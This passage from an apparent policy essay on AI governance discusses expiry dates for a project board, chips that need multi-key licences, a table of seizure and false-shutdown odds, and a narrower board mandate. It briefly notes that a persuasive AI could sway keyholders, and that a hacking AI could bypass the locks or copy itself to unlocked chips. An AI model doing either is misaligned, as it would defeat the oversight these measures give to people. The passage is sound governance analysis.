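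The law would also have to specify what happens when the powers lapse. If the project carried on without a board, expiry would make things worse. The system itself would have to stop or return to a few essential uses, and a board that had decided to ignore the law might prevent that.

Control of computing power could help to enforce the expiry date. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research into chips with regulatory controls built in. Such a chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, signed by several institutions that each held a key. Suppose there are five keyholders, and *m* of them must sign. If someone trying to seize the system has a chance *p* of winning over each keyholder, the chance of getting enough signatures is

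P = Σ C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders out of five. The table assumes that *p* is 20 per cent, and that each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to sign a legitimate licence.

| Signatures needed | Chance that someone can seize the system | Chance of a mistaken shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 20% | 10% |
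| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures makes both a seizure and a mistaken shutdown less likely than relying on one keyholder. Requiring all five makes a seizure very unlikely but would often shut the system down by mistake. The calculation assumes the keyholders are independent, but a very persuasive AI might influence all of them at once. The keyholders should therefore answer to different institutions, and ideally to different countries.

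The locks would also have to work against the AI they were meant to restrain. An AI that was good at hacking might bypass them or copy itself to chips without locks. Someone would have to inspect the data centres in person, and the keyholders would gain a great deal of power.

### A narrower mandate

A legislature could also give the board less power, letting it block training, internal use or release on safety grounds, but not operate the system, sell access to it or choose its military uses. A board that used this power badly could delay useful technology for years, and many people might die as a result if the technology were medical. But it would have no powerful system of its own to use against a legislature that voted to replace it.

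A narrow mandate moves the recall problem to the operator, because someone would still have to run the system. The operator would need the same limits, including shared keys and an expiry date. A legislature would have to impose these limits before the project became dominant, because afterwards it could do so only with the operator's cooperation.
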